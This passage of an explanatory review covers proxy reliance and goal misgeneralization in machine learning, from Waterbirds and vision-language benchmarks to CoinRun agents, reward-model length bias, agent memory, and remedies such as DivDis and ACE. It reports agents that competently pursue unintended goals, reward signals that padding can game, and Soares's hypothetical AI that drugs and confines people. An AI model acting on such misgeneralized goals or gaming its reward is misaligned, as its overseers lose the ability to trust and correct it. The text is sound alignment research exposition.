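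Removing the background raised accuracy to 38.1% and reduced the share of expected answers to 35.1%. "Background" may mean more than scenery here, because in a related experiment the researchers cropped the animals to the lower half, which also removed much of the body.

In that experiment, Vo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of the image encoder in a small model, LLaVA-OneVision. The encoder is the part that turns a picture into features. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.3% accuracy, and one trained on the last layer of the language model still reached 89.1%. The complete model scored 49.7%, about chance, because it almost always answered "four". As with the birds in Kirichenko and colleagues' networks, the model represented the right feature but did not use it. However, the complete model scored only 65.5% at telling four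 rectangles from five, where no learned association favored "four". Part of the failure is therefore a general weakness at counting.

An animal's species is also an unusually good proxy for its number of legs. "Four" is correct for almost every real photograph of a puma, so a model that answers this automatically would rarely be wrong outside the test. The habit matters more in tasks that involve finding exceptions, such as inspecting a product for defects.

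Newer models do better on this benchmark. GPT-5 scored 30.7% in Vo and colleagues' tests, and *SABRE* (2026) reports 60.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, though the test conditions may have differed. The same model scored 22.3% on *SABRE*'s own 600 pictures, which were designed to expose blind spots, so progress on one set of altered pictures evidently does not carry over fully to another.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) compares original and altered pictures in five areas. GPT-5's accuracy was lower on the altered pictures when it had to say whether an object was present (57.7%, down from 97.1%) and when it had to count (15.1%, down from 93.2%). On the altered counting pictures, 84.5% of its answers were wrong and gave the usual number. But its accuracy on industrial pictures rose from 72.6% to 85.1%, so altering a picture does not always make the question harder.

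### Does a larger model help?

Comparing small and large models from the same family is a more direct test of the scaling argument. In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) took real photographs of objects that usually appear together, erased one object, such as the wheels under a skateboard, and then asked models about it. The table combines their results with those from *Seeing What Is Actually There*. Results are in percent, and model sizes are in billions of parameters.

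| Model family | Sizes | Task | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 4 and 32 | Erased companion object | 50.1 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 and 72 | Erased companion object | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 and 27 | Erased companion object | 43.2 | 48.0 |
| InternVL2.5 | 8 and 26 | Erased companion object | 38.6 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 and 32 | Presence of an object | 31.9 | 74.4 |
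| Qwen3-VL | 8 and 32 | Counting | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 and 32 | Fashion | 32.5 | 27.3 |

The larger model in every family noticed missing objects more often, but all except one of the gains were modest for models three to ten times the size. Size did not help with counting. Vo and colleagues found something similar in two open model families, where the larger models gave the expected answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones. Perhaps models rely on expectation when their perception is unreliable, and scale has improved their object recognition more than their counting.

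Some of Zhou and colleagues' questions, such as what the wheels are made of, are also worded as if the erased object were still there. A wrong answer may therefore come from accepting the question's premise rather than from relying on which objects usually appear together. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help, and it lowered the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 64.5% to 58.9%.

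Text can act as a proxy too. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) tested models that combine video with a transcript on cases where the two conflict. The models, built on language models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, followed the transcript in 53–65% of these cases, although they solved 63–73% of them without the transcript. Accuracy showed no consistent trend with size, but the language models were all very small.

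The strongest models of late 2026 rarely fail on simple questions, but they are still inconsistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found that the top five models answered 96–98% of elementary questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer four related versions correctly every time. Most of the errors involved visual perception, and they did not necessarily come from reliance on proxy features.

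### Proxies for a good answer

Developers also train language models to produce answers that people prefer. They usually collect pairs of answers, ask people to choose the better one, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choice. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

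The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. The core feature is the answer's quality, but several other features can also predict people's choices. Thorough answers tend to be longer, and careful ones may have headings and lists. Answers that agree with the user may be popular because the user is right, or just because people like agreement.

Suppose people chose the longer answer in 65% of the pairs. A reward model that used only length could predict 65% of the choices correctly. If it scored the longer answer 0.62 points higher, it would give that answer a 65% chance of being chosen, since 1 / (1 + exp(−0.62)) is about 0.65. Length would fail to predict the other 35% of choices, so its correlation with preference is incomplete, like the correlation between background and bird type in Waterbirds.

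The consequences can be worse than for a classifier, however, because training the language model changes the answers that the reward model has to judge. If padding raises the score, the language model learns to pad, and length becomes a less reliable sign of quality than it was in the original pairs.

Balancing the data could reduce the problem. Giving each pair in which the shorter answer won 65/35, or about 1.86, times as much weight would make length alone predict no better than chance. The reward model could still rely on format or agreement, and it might undervalue answers that are better because they are longer. Balancing also assumes that people's choices reflect quality. If annotators choose long answers because they like length, the labels themselves are biased toward it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studies a related problem, "informativeness bias",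 in models that judge answers about pictures.

### Spurious patterns in agents' memory

An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, such as searching a shop or operating a simulated kitchen. Many agents store records of past tasks and retrieve the ones that seem relevant. *The Trap of Trajectory* (May 2026) points out that a misleading record stays available for later tasks, and that an agent that acts on it may write a new record that seems to confirm it.

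The study distinguishes three sources of spurious patterns:

- In explicit confounding, a recorded factor influences both what the agent retrieves and what it should do. A heating task brings up memories of microwaves and also requires a microwave. The agent may then go to the microwave whenever a memory mentions one.
- In unmeasured confounding, the shared cause is missing from the records, for example a user's unstated preference.
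- In collider bias, two unrelated factors both affect whether a record is stored, so they become correlated among the stored records. If an agent saves only tasks that were either easy or well planned, the difficult tasks in its memory will all be well planned.

The researchers built tests from four existing sets of agent tasks by looking for variables that were correlated but had no causal path between them. The table shows results on household tasks for Qwen3.6-27B, one of the three language models tested. The last three columns give the percentage of cases in which the agent's reasoning followed the spurious pattern.

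| Memory system | Accuracy on original tasks | Explicit confounding | Unmeasured confounding | Collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 15.8 |
| A-Mem | 76.3 | 39.5 | 61.8 | 33.2 |
| Mem0 | 63.7 | 44.8 | 68.3 | 37.6 |
| G-Memory | 68.9 | 48.3 | 73.7 | 41.5 |
| AriGraph | 86.2 | 52.7 | 77.4 | 45.8 |

Memory made the agent more accurate on the original tasks but also much more likely to follow spurious patterns. The comparison with no memory is a little unfair, since an agent that retrieves nothing cannot be misled by a record. But AriGraph was both the most accurate system tested and the most easily misled. The researchers explain that a system that retrieves related records well will also retrieve misleading ones, because it selects both by association.

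They describe unmeasured confounding as the main weakness in most of their results. But on shopping tasks with the same language model, collider bias misled the agent more often under all four memory systems. Unmeasured confounding is also hard to confirm, because the method infers a hidden cause when it finds no other explanation in the records.

When the agent stores a record, their remedy, CAMEL, removes the part of the record's representation that comes from the shared context. At retrieval, it slightly alters the representations in directions that should not matter and demotes records whose ranking changes. CAMEL reduced all three kinds of error without retraining the language model, and accuracy on the original tasks stayed the same or improved.

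### Group DRO for language models

Language-model developers have adapted group DRO by changing what counts as a group. In DoReMi, a method for choosing pretraining data, the groups are sources of text, such as web pages and books. In preference tuning, the groups can be sets of users, so that training prioritizes the users whom the model serves worst.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines the groups by difficulty. It starts from the standard method, in which a model attempts each mathematics problem several times and receives a reward for each correct answer. Training compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If one of four attempts gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43,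 or about 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely.

The standard method samples all problems equally often, so easy ones can take up much of the training. Prompt-GDRO, one of two methods in the paper, changes this as follows:

1. Keep a running record of how often at least one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, and use this rate to place the problem in a difficulty group. Move it to another group only when the rate crosses the boundary by a set margin, so that chance results don't keep moving it back and forth.
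2. Give each group b a score S_b, and update it with the mean loss L_b of the group's problems in the current batch: S_b ← (1 − β) · S_b + β · L_b. The constant β controls how quickly the score changes.
3. Raise the weights of groups with high scores, much as the original group DRO algorithm does.
4. Multiply the advantages by the group's weight when updating the model.

The score uses the mean loss so that a group does not gain weight just because it contains many problems. In the example above, a weight of 1.5 would raise the correct attempt's advantage from 1.73 to 2.60. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero, so the model cannot learn from those rewards at any weight. Most of the benefit should therefore come from problems that the model solves only occasionally. Panaganti and colleagues found that the weight moved toward problems at the edge of the model's ability.

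Their other method, Rollout-GDRO, does not change the weights. It gives some groups more attempts while keeping the average number fixed. In their analysis, the best number of attempts grows with the square root of the variance in the training signal, so a group with four times the variance should get twice as many attempts.

They tested both methods on models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Compared with standard training, Prompt-GDRO raised the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0%, respectively. Rollout-GDRO raised it by 10.6%, 10.6% and 9.2%. These are relative gains, so a 10% gain would raise a score from 50% to 55%. The researchers did not test the two methods together.

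These results show that group DRO's weighting can make training more efficient, but they are not evidence that it reduces reliance on proxies. A problem may be in a hard group because a familiar shortcut fails on it, or because it requires a long calculation. Like JTT, the method uses a model's failures to decide what to emphasize, but it doesn't check whether those failures share a spurious feature.

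## Is goal misgeneralization the same failure?

Most of the models described so far give one answer per example. Alignment researchers worry more about agents, which take many actions in a row and often learn through reinforcement learning, a method that makes actions more likely if they led to reward. Agents can also rely on proxies. The standard demonstration uses a simple video game and partly resembles Waterbirds.

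### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates every level. The agent starts on the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching it ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers trained a network on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it with the coin at a random reachable location.

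The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It sometimes touched a coin in its path. To measure how often this would happen by accident, the researchers also tested it with an invisible coin. The agent missed the visible coin a little less often than the invisible one, so seeing the coin may have influenced it slightly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost no difference between visible and invisible coins.

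The training levels varied widely in layout, but the coin's position never changed. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent collected it far more reliably in the test, and randomizing it in more levels helped further. In the replication, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make the agent collect coins anywhere.

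### Corners, colours and keys

A second experiment used a maze in which a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When training varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent relied on location less as the region widened, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Heading for the upper right presumably remained a good strategy for most of these positions.

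In another maze, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The test offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). This is a failure only if the designer wanted lines rather than yellow things, and the training data is consistent with either goal.

Later work makes it doubtful that agents prefer colour to shape, as this result seems to show. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that shrinking the picture for the network made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only a fifth of the time. They removed this difference and still got the original result. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

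Their explanation is that a screen makes yellow from red and green light, which the network receives as separate channels. An agent that learned to find the yellow line through the red channel will barely detect a green line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that uses the green channel can detect both objects, so its choice may depend on shape. The random seed alone could change an agent's preference. In a regression, an agent's choice between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

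*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite preference. Across 108 agents trained to reach objects of various shapes and colours, shape tended to matter more than colour. The 89% describes one network's behaviour in one maze, so it is weak evidence about agents in general.

In the last game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and before opening the last chest, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. Waterbirds has no counterpart to this proxy, because a key is a means to the reward, while the water behind a bird only accompanies the label.

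### Two proxies in one agent

The agents in these experiments have an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to determine which of the actor's moves to encourage. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the CoinRun agent's actor and critic had learned the same proxy.

The researchers first compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor with the same proxy should have stayed there or come back, but the agent ran on through the wall in all 114 cases. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while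 the actor had learned to move right.

A classifier learns directly from the labels, but the reward in CoinRun reaches the actor partly through the critic. The actor and the critic can therefore each learn a proxy, and the actor might not go to the coin even if the critic values it correctly.

### A language model that asks what 6 is

The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, a prompt with ten sample dialogues. In each, a computer asked a user for the values of the unknown letters in an expression such as j + o − 6 and then gave the answer. All ten expressions contained exactly two unknowns.

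Gopher correctly handled new expressions with one or three unknowns, but when an expression had no unknowns, it often asked a needless question. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked what 6 was before answering 8, although the prompt instructed it to give the value once all the variables were known. Shah and colleagues describe the unintended goal as asking at least one question before answering.

Their definition concerns only behaviour, and does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything. It therefore covers this case, even though "goal" may seem too strong a word for behaviour that simply imitating the samples would also produce.

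### Comparing CoinRun with Waterbirds

The table compares the main CoinRun experiment with ordinary training on Waterbirds.

| | Waterbirds | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One label per image | A long series of moves |
| Training signal | The correct label | Reward for reaching the coin |
| Core feature | Bird | Coin |
| Proxy | Background | Right-hand end of the level |
| Exceptions in training | 240 of 4,795 images | None |
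| Failure in the test | Wrong label on 21–40% of images in the minority groups | Competent run past the coin in most levels |

In both cases the training signal is correct. The birds in Waterbirds are labeled correctly, and CoinRun rewards the agent only for reaching the coin. But a model can do well in training without using the intended feature. CoinRun is most like the version of Waterbirds in which every training image shows the bird against its usual background.

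The networks in that version also kept an ability they failed to use. They recognized birds well against plain grey, and Kirichenko and colleagues restored most of their accuracy by retraining only the last layer. These results fit the CoinRun paper's central distinction between failures of capability and failures of goal. In slides on the paper, Langosco and colleagues illustrate a capability failure by changing the contrast of the game's picture. When the coin is moved instead, the agent still plays well.

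To make the distinction precise, the paper compares two explanations of the path an agent takes. One is that an agent was heading for some goal. The other is that a "device" was following a fixed rule linking what it encountered to its next move. Each explanation averages over the possible goals or rules, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

p_agent(path) = Σ p(path | goal) · prior(goal)

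p_device(path) = Σ p(path | rule) · prior(rule)

Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low in the new setting and p_agent is higher than p_device on average. The researchers tested this definition on scripted paths through a small grid. The probability that a path came from an agent was 99.99% for paths that led straight to the goal's old position and about 7% for paths that mostly wandered at random. The definition can therefore separate clear cases, but the researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

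This test reveals little in Waterbirds because the network gives each image a single label instead of taking a series of steps. There are only two labels, so any mistake on a waterbird in a forest produces "landbird", the label that matches the background, whether the network relied on the trees or failed to make out the bird. A tester can separate these explanations only by comparing many images, or by changing the background and keeping the bird.

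Shah and colleagues use a different definition, which applies to any learning system. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but must behave as if it were doing some other task well. A network trained on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird type meets the first condition, as last-layer retraining shows. It meets the second only in part, because in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests such a network classified about 62% of the images in its worst group by background, so it was not a good background detector either. It used a mixture of the two features, while the CoinRun agent followed its proxy almost exclusively.

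Agents' choices can also follow a pattern that makes the word "goal" more informative. Brown and Young tested their agents on pairs of objects that had not appeared together in training. For each agent, they gave every object a score and predicted that the agent would more often choose the higher-scoring object. The predictions were right for 89.7% of the pairs held out when fitting the scores. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although training had never rewarded consistency across these pairs.

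### Wrong answers and competent pursuit

Alignment researchers treat these failures separately mainly because of the harm a capable agent could do. Misclassifying one bird does not affect the next image, but an agent's mistakes can build on each other, and its skill can make the outcome worse.

Shah and colleagues give an example from a three-dimensional game in which an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully and lost reward at each wrong sphere. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though it could observe its past rewards. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it merely got stuck.

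Classifiers can also do worse than chance, as the background rule does on the minority groups in Waterbirds. But the damage per image is limited, while an agent that keeps acting may reach ever worse situations. So far the evidence for this difference comes mostly from games, and Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to fail. Such examples show that the failure can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it does.

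Some agents also follow a proxy but still get the final answer right. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended Sagawa and colleagues' description of groups to language models that can search the web or run Python code. They trained a model with reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. Every factual question, but no mathematics problem, carried a tag that looked like a web-index reference.

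They then added the tag to school mathematics problems. The model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Its accuracy was nearly the same (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without), so an accuracy benchmark would hardly have detected the problem. Tags associated with Python had no comparable effect on factual questions. The model had made little progress on the mathematics problems that called for Python, which suggests that it had to learn to use a tool well before a tag could trigger that tool's use. If so, an agent can become more vulnerable to a proxy as it becomes more capable.

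### Two per cent and five per cent

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels largely corrected the CoinRun agent. In Waterbirds, the background doesn't match the bird in 5% of training images, yet ordinary networks still misclassify 40% of waterbirds on land. This difference doesn't show that agents need fewer exceptions than classifiers.

The number of exceptions matters as well as their share. Ordinary networks can memorize the 240 exceptions in Waterbirds. If the 2% applied to the usual 100,000 levels, the agent had about 2,000 levels with randomly placed coins, each with many different screens, which are probably much harder to memorize.

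The core features also differ in difficulty, since the coin is a simple object in a cartoon-like game, while the birds belong to many species and appear in many poses. The scores differ too. Worst-group accuracy counts correct labels, while the CoinRun figure counts how often the agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level. An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes.

The 2% share is not a threshold either. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that it was the smallest nonzero share the CoinRun researchers tried. In their own three games, they varied the share of levels in which the proxy and the intended goal called for different behaviour. With ordinary training, the agents needed about 10% of levels to be of this kind in two of the games, one with cheese in a corner and one with keys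 and chests, but only about 1% in the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

Rare exceptions may not be enough to stop an agent from learning the proxy. Suppose each level's return lies between 0 and 1, and the proxy and the intended goal conflict in a share α of the levels. An agent that follows the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops at any policy within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at this one. The same reasoning applies to Waterbirds, where classifying by background alone lowers average accuracy by only 5 points. The calculation proves that the proxy can survive training, but whether it does depends on what the network learns most easily, including its bias toward simple features.

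Comparing each task with and without exceptions is more informative. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests, the exceptions in Waterbirds more than doubled worst-group accuracy. A small number of exceptions therefore helped a lot in both tasks, although many errors remained in Waterbirds.

### How researchers describe the relationship

Langosco and colleagues classify goal misgeneralization as an out-of-distribution failure. They cite the work on shortcut learning and invariant risk minimization, and say that CoinRun and the mazes are underspecified in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. They call the existing research "largely complementary" to their own, and suggest that invariant learning might help an agent find the true cause of its reward. But they think that research doesn't distinguish between failing incompetently and competently pursuing the wrong goal, a distinction they credit to earlier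 alignment writing.

Shah and colleagues treat goal misgeneralization as one part of the wider problem of robustness, and say that spurious correlations in image classification can count as examples of it. In one of their examples, a classifier's intended goal is detecting wolves, its actual goal is detecting snow, and its capability is "image feature detection". Almost any working image classifier has that capability, so the requirement of competence excludes very little. For classifiers, "goal misgeneralization" then means nearly the same as reliance on a proxy.

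Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish the two differently. They consider goal misgeneralization similar to shortcut learning, but say it involves a shortcut reward function rather than a shortcut policy. "Keep moving right" is a policy, whereas "reach the corner" is a goal that requires different moves in different mazes. By this standard, the cheese maze is a better example than CoinRun, whose agent ran straight through the wall as if from habit.

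Not everyone who studies agents uses the newer term. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) considers a robot that picks up objects and may learn to rely on the background's texture instead of the object's shape and position. The paper calls this shortcut learning and, like the work on images, describes it in terms of core and shortcut features.

### Soares's objection to the word

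In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), the alignment researcher Nate Soares objects to the word "misgeneralization". He describes two AIs that both appear to make people happy during training. The first cares about a concept of happiness that resembles ours in ordinary cases, but once it is powerful it locks people in cells and drugs them. The second cares only about other things, such as acquiring energy and memory, and these aims happen to balance in a way that makes people happy until its situation changes.

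Soares thinks the word "misgeneralization" is misleading in both cases and worse in the second, because the AI had no concept of happiness to generalize wrongly. The analogy is with evolution, which selected primates for leaving descendants. A concept of reproductive fitness had never guided human behaviour, so humans were not misapplying one when they invented condoms. The remedies also differ, since the first AI needs a better concept and the second needs to care about one concept in the first place.

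People who confuse the two may expect the problem to disappear as AI improves. Soares argues that a capable AI will probably understand what humans mean by happiness but will not necessarily pursue it. The Waterbirds experiments offer a modest parallel, since a network can represent the bird and still label the image by its background. But adjusting a classifier's last layer is much easier than changing what a powerful agent pursues.

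In the replies to the post, one of the CoinRun researchers argued that the first AI is not a case of goal misgeneralization. If its designers rewarded it for making people happy and it does so in a horrible way, it still scores well on the training objective, so they specified the wrong objective. The same researcher said the paper's definition was flawed in many ways, but knew of no definition with smaller flaws. Another reply defended the term as a description of behaviour and compared the CoinRun agent to a classifier that detects snow instead of huskies.

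The disagreement is partly about whether "misgeneralization" describes a model's observed behaviour or a concept inside it. The word fits the behaviour of both the agent and the classifier, but neither experiment establishes that the model had the intended concept and extended it wrongly. Soares's distinction matters most when choosing a remedy, because either cause could produce the same behaviour.

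### How independent were the discoveries?

The two lines of research began separately. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of concerns related to goal misgeneralization to at least 2016, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano wrote about systems that might develop their own objectives during training. That same year, Ribeiro and colleagues published the classifier that detected snow, which they had deliberately trained using only wolves photographed in snow. In 2018 Christiano distinguished benign failures, in which an agent stops acting capably, from malign ones, in which it capably pursues an unintended objective.

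Both literatures advanced in 2019. In June, Hubinger and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization* analysed models that learn to search internally for ways to achieve an objective, which may differ from the training objective. Vladimir Mikulik distinguished robustness of capabilities from robustness of objectives in a forum post the same year. Arjovsky and colleagues released invariant risk minimization in July, and Waterbirds followed later in the year. By then, Hubinger had proposed testing an agent in a maze with a misplaced goal, and Matthew Barnett had proposed the game with keys and chests.

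A first version of the CoinRun paper appeared in May 2021. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) described the results to alignment researchers on 23 June. The early versions, including *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey), used the term "objective robustness failure". Rohin Shah later proposed "goal misgeneralization", which the published 2022 paper used.

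The original concerns therefore look largely independent. Alignment researchers reasoned from evolution and hypothetical advanced systems, while researchers on spurious correlations started from errors in actual datasets. The related-work section of Sagawa and colleagues' paper covers fairness, robust optimization and invariant prediction, but not alignment. The early alignment writers also worried about a narrower mechanism, in which models conduct an internal search. The CoinRun paper states that its experiments do not demonstrate this.

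The CoinRun experiments were less independent of the literature on shortcuts, invariance and underspecification. The ideas for two of the games came from alignment forums, but the published paper uses that literature to explain the results. David Krueger, a coauthor, had also led work on risk extrapolation, a method for learning predictors that hold across environments. He joined after the first version of the paper, so his earlier work may have shaped the explanation more than the experiments.

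The two papers also share a funder, Open Philanthropy, which supports AI safety research among other causes. Sagawa and colleagues also acknowledge funding from the Toyota Research Institute, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge the AI Safety Camp, a programme that brought the original authors together. So an organization concerned with risks from AI was already funding work on spurious correlations in 2019. That makes the two fields less separate than their different vocabularies make them seem, but a shared funder is not evidence that either group took its idea from the other.

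## What have alignment researchers taken from this work?

Alignment surveys now use much of this vocabulary. In *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) treat learning under distribution shift as one of the field's main problems and discuss distributionally robust optimization and invariant risk minimization as possible remedies. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches particular kinds of shift with safety problems, so that methods for one might help with the other.

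Other researchers have adapted the datasets and training methods themselves. They mostly work with complete correlations, for which group DRO was not designed.

### Faces with captions

Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduced the HappyFaces dataset. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word HAPPY or SAD written on it. In the labelled images the caption always matches the expression, so a classifier could learn to use either one. A second, unlabelled set contains all four combinations. An algorithm has to use both sets to produce one classifier for expressions and another for captions. A person can then choose between the classifiers by labelling an image that they classify differently.

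The benchmark treats neither classifier as correct in itself, since a developer might want to detect emotions or to extract text.

Difficulty depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled images in which caption and expression conflict. Each score is the two classifiers' average accuracy on a set with equal numbers of each caption-expression combination. Two classifiers that both read the caption would score 75%, because they would get every caption and half of the expressions right. Aligned AI reported a best score of 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%.

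In the comments, one reader pointed out that removing the exceptions from Waterbirds would give an equally hard but more natural test. Lee and colleagues used this version. Another reader asked how to stop competitors from cropping the images and training separately on the face and the text. The answer was to ask them not to cheat, since cropping relies on already knowing the two features. A third reader replied that a customer buying a safety system would want it to include such knowledge.

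### Classifiers that disagree

Lee and colleagues had developed their method, DivDis, for this kind of problem. It gives one network two output layers, called heads, and trains them with three aims:

- Both heads should classify the labelled images correctly.
- On unlabelled images, one head's answer should reveal as little as possible about the other's.
- Each head should use the labels in roughly the expected proportions, so that it cannot meet the second aim by always giving the same answer.

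A head that always contradicts the other may use the same feature in reverse, so maximizing disagreement would not be enough. After training, the developer labels the images on which the heads disagree most (16 in most of the experiments) and keeps the head that classifies them more accurately.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent after training without exceptions. The two CelebA tasks use attributes other than the usual hair colour and gender.

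| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0 | 26.5 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA: open mouth, with lipstick as proxy | 57.0 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA: attractiveness, with smiling as proxy | 41.1 | 59.8 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| MultiNLI | 22.8 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

This comparison favours DivDis because only DivDis had unlabelled examples of the missing groups and 16 extra labels. ERM's 7.0% on Waterbirds is also well below the scores other researchers reported for ERM trained on data without exceptions. In a fairer test that gave the other methods extra labels too, DivDis with four labels still beat both last-layer retraining and ERM with 128.

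The gain was much smaller on chest X-rays, where the correlation arose naturally. For patients with a collapsed lung but no chest tube, DivDis scored 0.737 and ERM 0.717, where 0.5 is chance.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains one model normally, then trains a second on the same labelled data with a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled data:

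penalty = −log [ p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) ]

Here p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to label 0, and the other terms follow the same notation. Suppose the first model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9. If the second model also gives it 0.9, the bracket is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives it 0.1, the bracket is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20.

D-BAT raised test accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2% on handwritten digits whose colour always matched the digit in training. On Shah and colleagues' images of a digit above a car or truck, it raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3%, but only to 58.0% when the unlabelled images contained other objects instead of cars and trucks.

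Pagliardini and colleagues also describe how the method can fail. If the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the second model can learn that difference and reverse its answers on the unlabelled ones. It then disagrees with the first model, as required, without having learned a new feature.

### The ACE loss, step by step

Both methods make assumptions about how often the two features conflict. If the bird and the background conflict in only 10% of the unlabelled images, a perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier would agree on the other 90%. DivDis would penalize this pair because one classifier's answer predicts the other's, and D-BAT would penalize it for agreeing.

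Daniels and colleagues, some of whom work at Aligned AI, designed ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) to avoid this problem. The developer sets a lower bound on the mix rate, and ACE encourages disagreement on only that share of the unlabelled images. With two heads, each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary loss of both heads on a batch of labelled images.
2. For each unlabelled image, compute the probability of the two patterns of disagreement. If head 1 gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.7 and head 2 gives it 0.4, the pattern "waterbird, landbird" has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the reverse pattern has 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.
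3. For each pattern, select the k images that fit it best. With 64 unlabelled images and a bound of 10% divided equally between the patterns, k is 3.
4. Treat the pattern as the correct pair of labels for the selected images, and add the loss on those labels to the ordinary loss.
5. Update the network, and select again with the next batch.

The loss on the unlabelled images is therefore

mean over the first k images of [ ℓ(1; head 1) + ℓ(0; head 2) ] + mean over the second k images of [ ℓ(0; head 1) + ℓ(1; head 2) ]

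where 1 stands for "waterbird", 0 for "landbird", and ℓ is the usual classification loss. The heads become more confident where they already disagree most, and can agree on all the other images. In practice the bound starts at zero and rises during training, since the first disagreements are often unreliable.

One pattern of conflict can be much more common than the other. In the unlabelled CelebA data, one pattern made up 49% of the images and the other 1%. For such datasets, ACE ranks cases of both patterns together and takes the most probable.

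If both heads are correct and certain, their loss on the unlabelled images is zero, as long as the bound is no higher than the true rate. If the bound is too high, ACE has to select images on which the features agree and push the heads apart there. A low loss does not guarantee that the heads have learned the right features. Daniels and colleagues warn that the heads can learn to disagree about something unrelated while still doing well on the labelled data.

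### How well ACE works

The 2025 experiments used six datasets without exceptions, including Waterbirds and CelebA, and varied the mix rate from 10% to 100%. ACE with a bound of 10% did best when the true rate was 10%. With a bound of 50%, it did best at rates of 50% or more but poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, as expected from their assumptions.

ACE with the 50% bound had the best or nearly the best worst-group accuracy at almost every mix rate on the versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI without exceptions. The researchers used labelled test data to match each head to a feature, so these scores depend on a perfect choice between the two heads.

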